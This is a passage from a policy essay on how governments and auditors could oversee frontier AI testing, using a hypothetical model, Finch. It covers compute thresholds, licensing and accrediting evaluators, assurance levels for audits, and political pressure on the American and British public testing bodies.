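This fine is tiny compared with the European maximum of 3%, and delaying Finch for a day could cost Northgate more. Northgate might worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit from victims.

A company could also fall outside the law without making its model safer. If Northgate found a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, the model might drop below 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold for its stricter rules is lower, at 10²⁵, so it covers more models but has the same weakness. A computing threshold is easy to check before a model is tested, so it works better for choosing which models to examine than for measuring how dangerous they are.

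Governments could also license evaluators. A Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, but it stalled in 2025. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but if Northgate could choose among several licensed ones, it could still look for the most lenient.

In Congress, several bipartisan proposals would require independent audits, tests before release, or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam notes that none has become law. A narrower bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the American testing centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

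Anthropic has written its own AI safety bill, a confidential draft that Politico published in October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

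The court test would put the burden of proof on the government. The trial with 80 novices was inconclusive, so the government could not have used it to prove an imminent catastrophe, and Northgate would have been free to release Finch. Arbitrary decisions are a real concern after the disputes over Mythos and GPT-5.6, and courts do protect companies from them. Congress could keep that protection and still require companies to show that their models are safe enough.

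State AI laws may not last in their present form. The White House's December 2025 *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* directed the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and those that a federal task force should examine. A single national law would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, Illinois might lose its audits before the first one took place.

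### Auditing the auditors

None of these laws deals fully with what happens when a company hires a poor auditor. To help, Brundage and colleagues proposed grades for how thorough an audit is, accreditation for auditors, and a body that oversees them.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves and are unrelated to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the third and fourth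 are not yet feasible.

The levels would help people interpret a reassuring report. Suppose the biologists tested Finch for four days with only the information Northgate gave them. Their report might still give Finch's score as 62, but a level 1 label would show that the biologists had not checked whether Northgate had supplied the right version. A level 2 audit might also examine how Northgate's own employees use Finch and how its managers decided on 70. A higher level makes it harder to fool the auditors, but it doesn't make the company's threshold stricter.

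Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the model. This would prevent Northgate from advertising an old audit of Finch for years while changing the product.

The overseer would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies, and a government agency has to approve its standards. An AI version could revoke an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would have reason to fear being too lenient as well as too strict.

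Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors under that system, so an overseer would not stop AI companies from paying their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditing and the AI industry. An overseer could go further by publishing a minimum threshold for each risk, but it would then be making a value judgement for the public and would need some democratic authority.

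The arrangements divide the main decisions as follows:

| Arrangement | Names the risks | Sets the threshold | Picks the evaluator | Can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | The institute, for its own tests | The company, for its own decisions | The government, if the company grants access | The company; public agencies can issue warnings |
| American centre | The government | No published threshold | The government, with the company's consent | The company, or the White House through other powers |
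| EU Code | The Code, plus further risks the company identifies | The company, which must justify it | Usually the company | The European Commission |
| White House Accord | The Accord, in broad terms | The companies | The company | The company's board |
| Illinois law | The legislature | The company, in its framework | The company | The attorney general |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Four broad categories, for auditors to apply | Laws, industry practice and company policies; auditors can add criteria | Probably the company, from accredited auditors | Regulators, if the law allows; the overseer can discipline auditors |

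### Can governments be trusted with the job?

The American centre's recent history is a good reason to worry about political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

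Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The British institute's experience gives this some support, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister and Transformer thinks it has more influence across government than its American counterpart. But the institute is part of a government department, so a less friendly minister could presumably restrict it too. A law could protect both organisations by giving their directors fixed terms and requiring each organisation to publish its results by a set date. Publication would matter most, because a minister can more easily ignore a finding that nobody else has seen.

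A public tester that is independent of ministers should still be accountable to others. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained that the British institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. A public tester with power over AI companies would need to answer such requests promptly.

Governments also struggle to hire experts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people who can test AI models can easily earn more in private companies. He proposed recruiting them for "tours of duty", which would bring in current knowledge but might make testers reluctant to offend a future employer. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, though a long one could put off good applicants. The British institute shows that money makes a difference. It has more than three times the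 American centre's staff, and it built a test that some of the world's most capable hacking models had to do original research to solve.

Legislation is much slower than testing. Illinois passed its law in 2026, but its audits do not start until 2028, and Northgate might have replaced Finch several times by then. The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November and published the results on 1 December. A legislature can therefore set lasting duties, such as giving testers access and acting on their findings, and leave the choice of test to people who can change it quickly. This arrangement fails if the legislature leaves out the duty to act on findings.

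AI companies will also lobby over any law that affects them. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Their support might show that they want outside checks, or that the law requires little beyond what they already do. OpenAI has also asked politicians to give the American testing centre more money, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid scrutiny. When companies lobby on a public bill, opponents can at least respond. TechNet objected to audits during the debate in Illinois and lost, but nobody outside Anthropic had a similar chance to argue over which proposals it funded in 2024.

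More troubling, governments want powerful AI for themselves. President Trump has made winning the AI race with China a priority, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). A model that can break into a hardened network endangers the public but is also useful to an intelligence agency. In the United States, the head of one such agency decides which models qualify for review before release. The British institute's interim director in 2025 had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's communications intelligence agency.

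These agencies know a lot about cyberattacks, so excluding them would make the tests worse. They could help design a test without deciding what result is acceptable. An elected legislature could set a limit in public, and testers who don't plan to use the model could report whether the model exceeds that limit. If the legislature had set the limit for Finch at 50, and the testers had published its score of 62, a minister who wanted Finch for the intelligence services would have to defend an exception in public.
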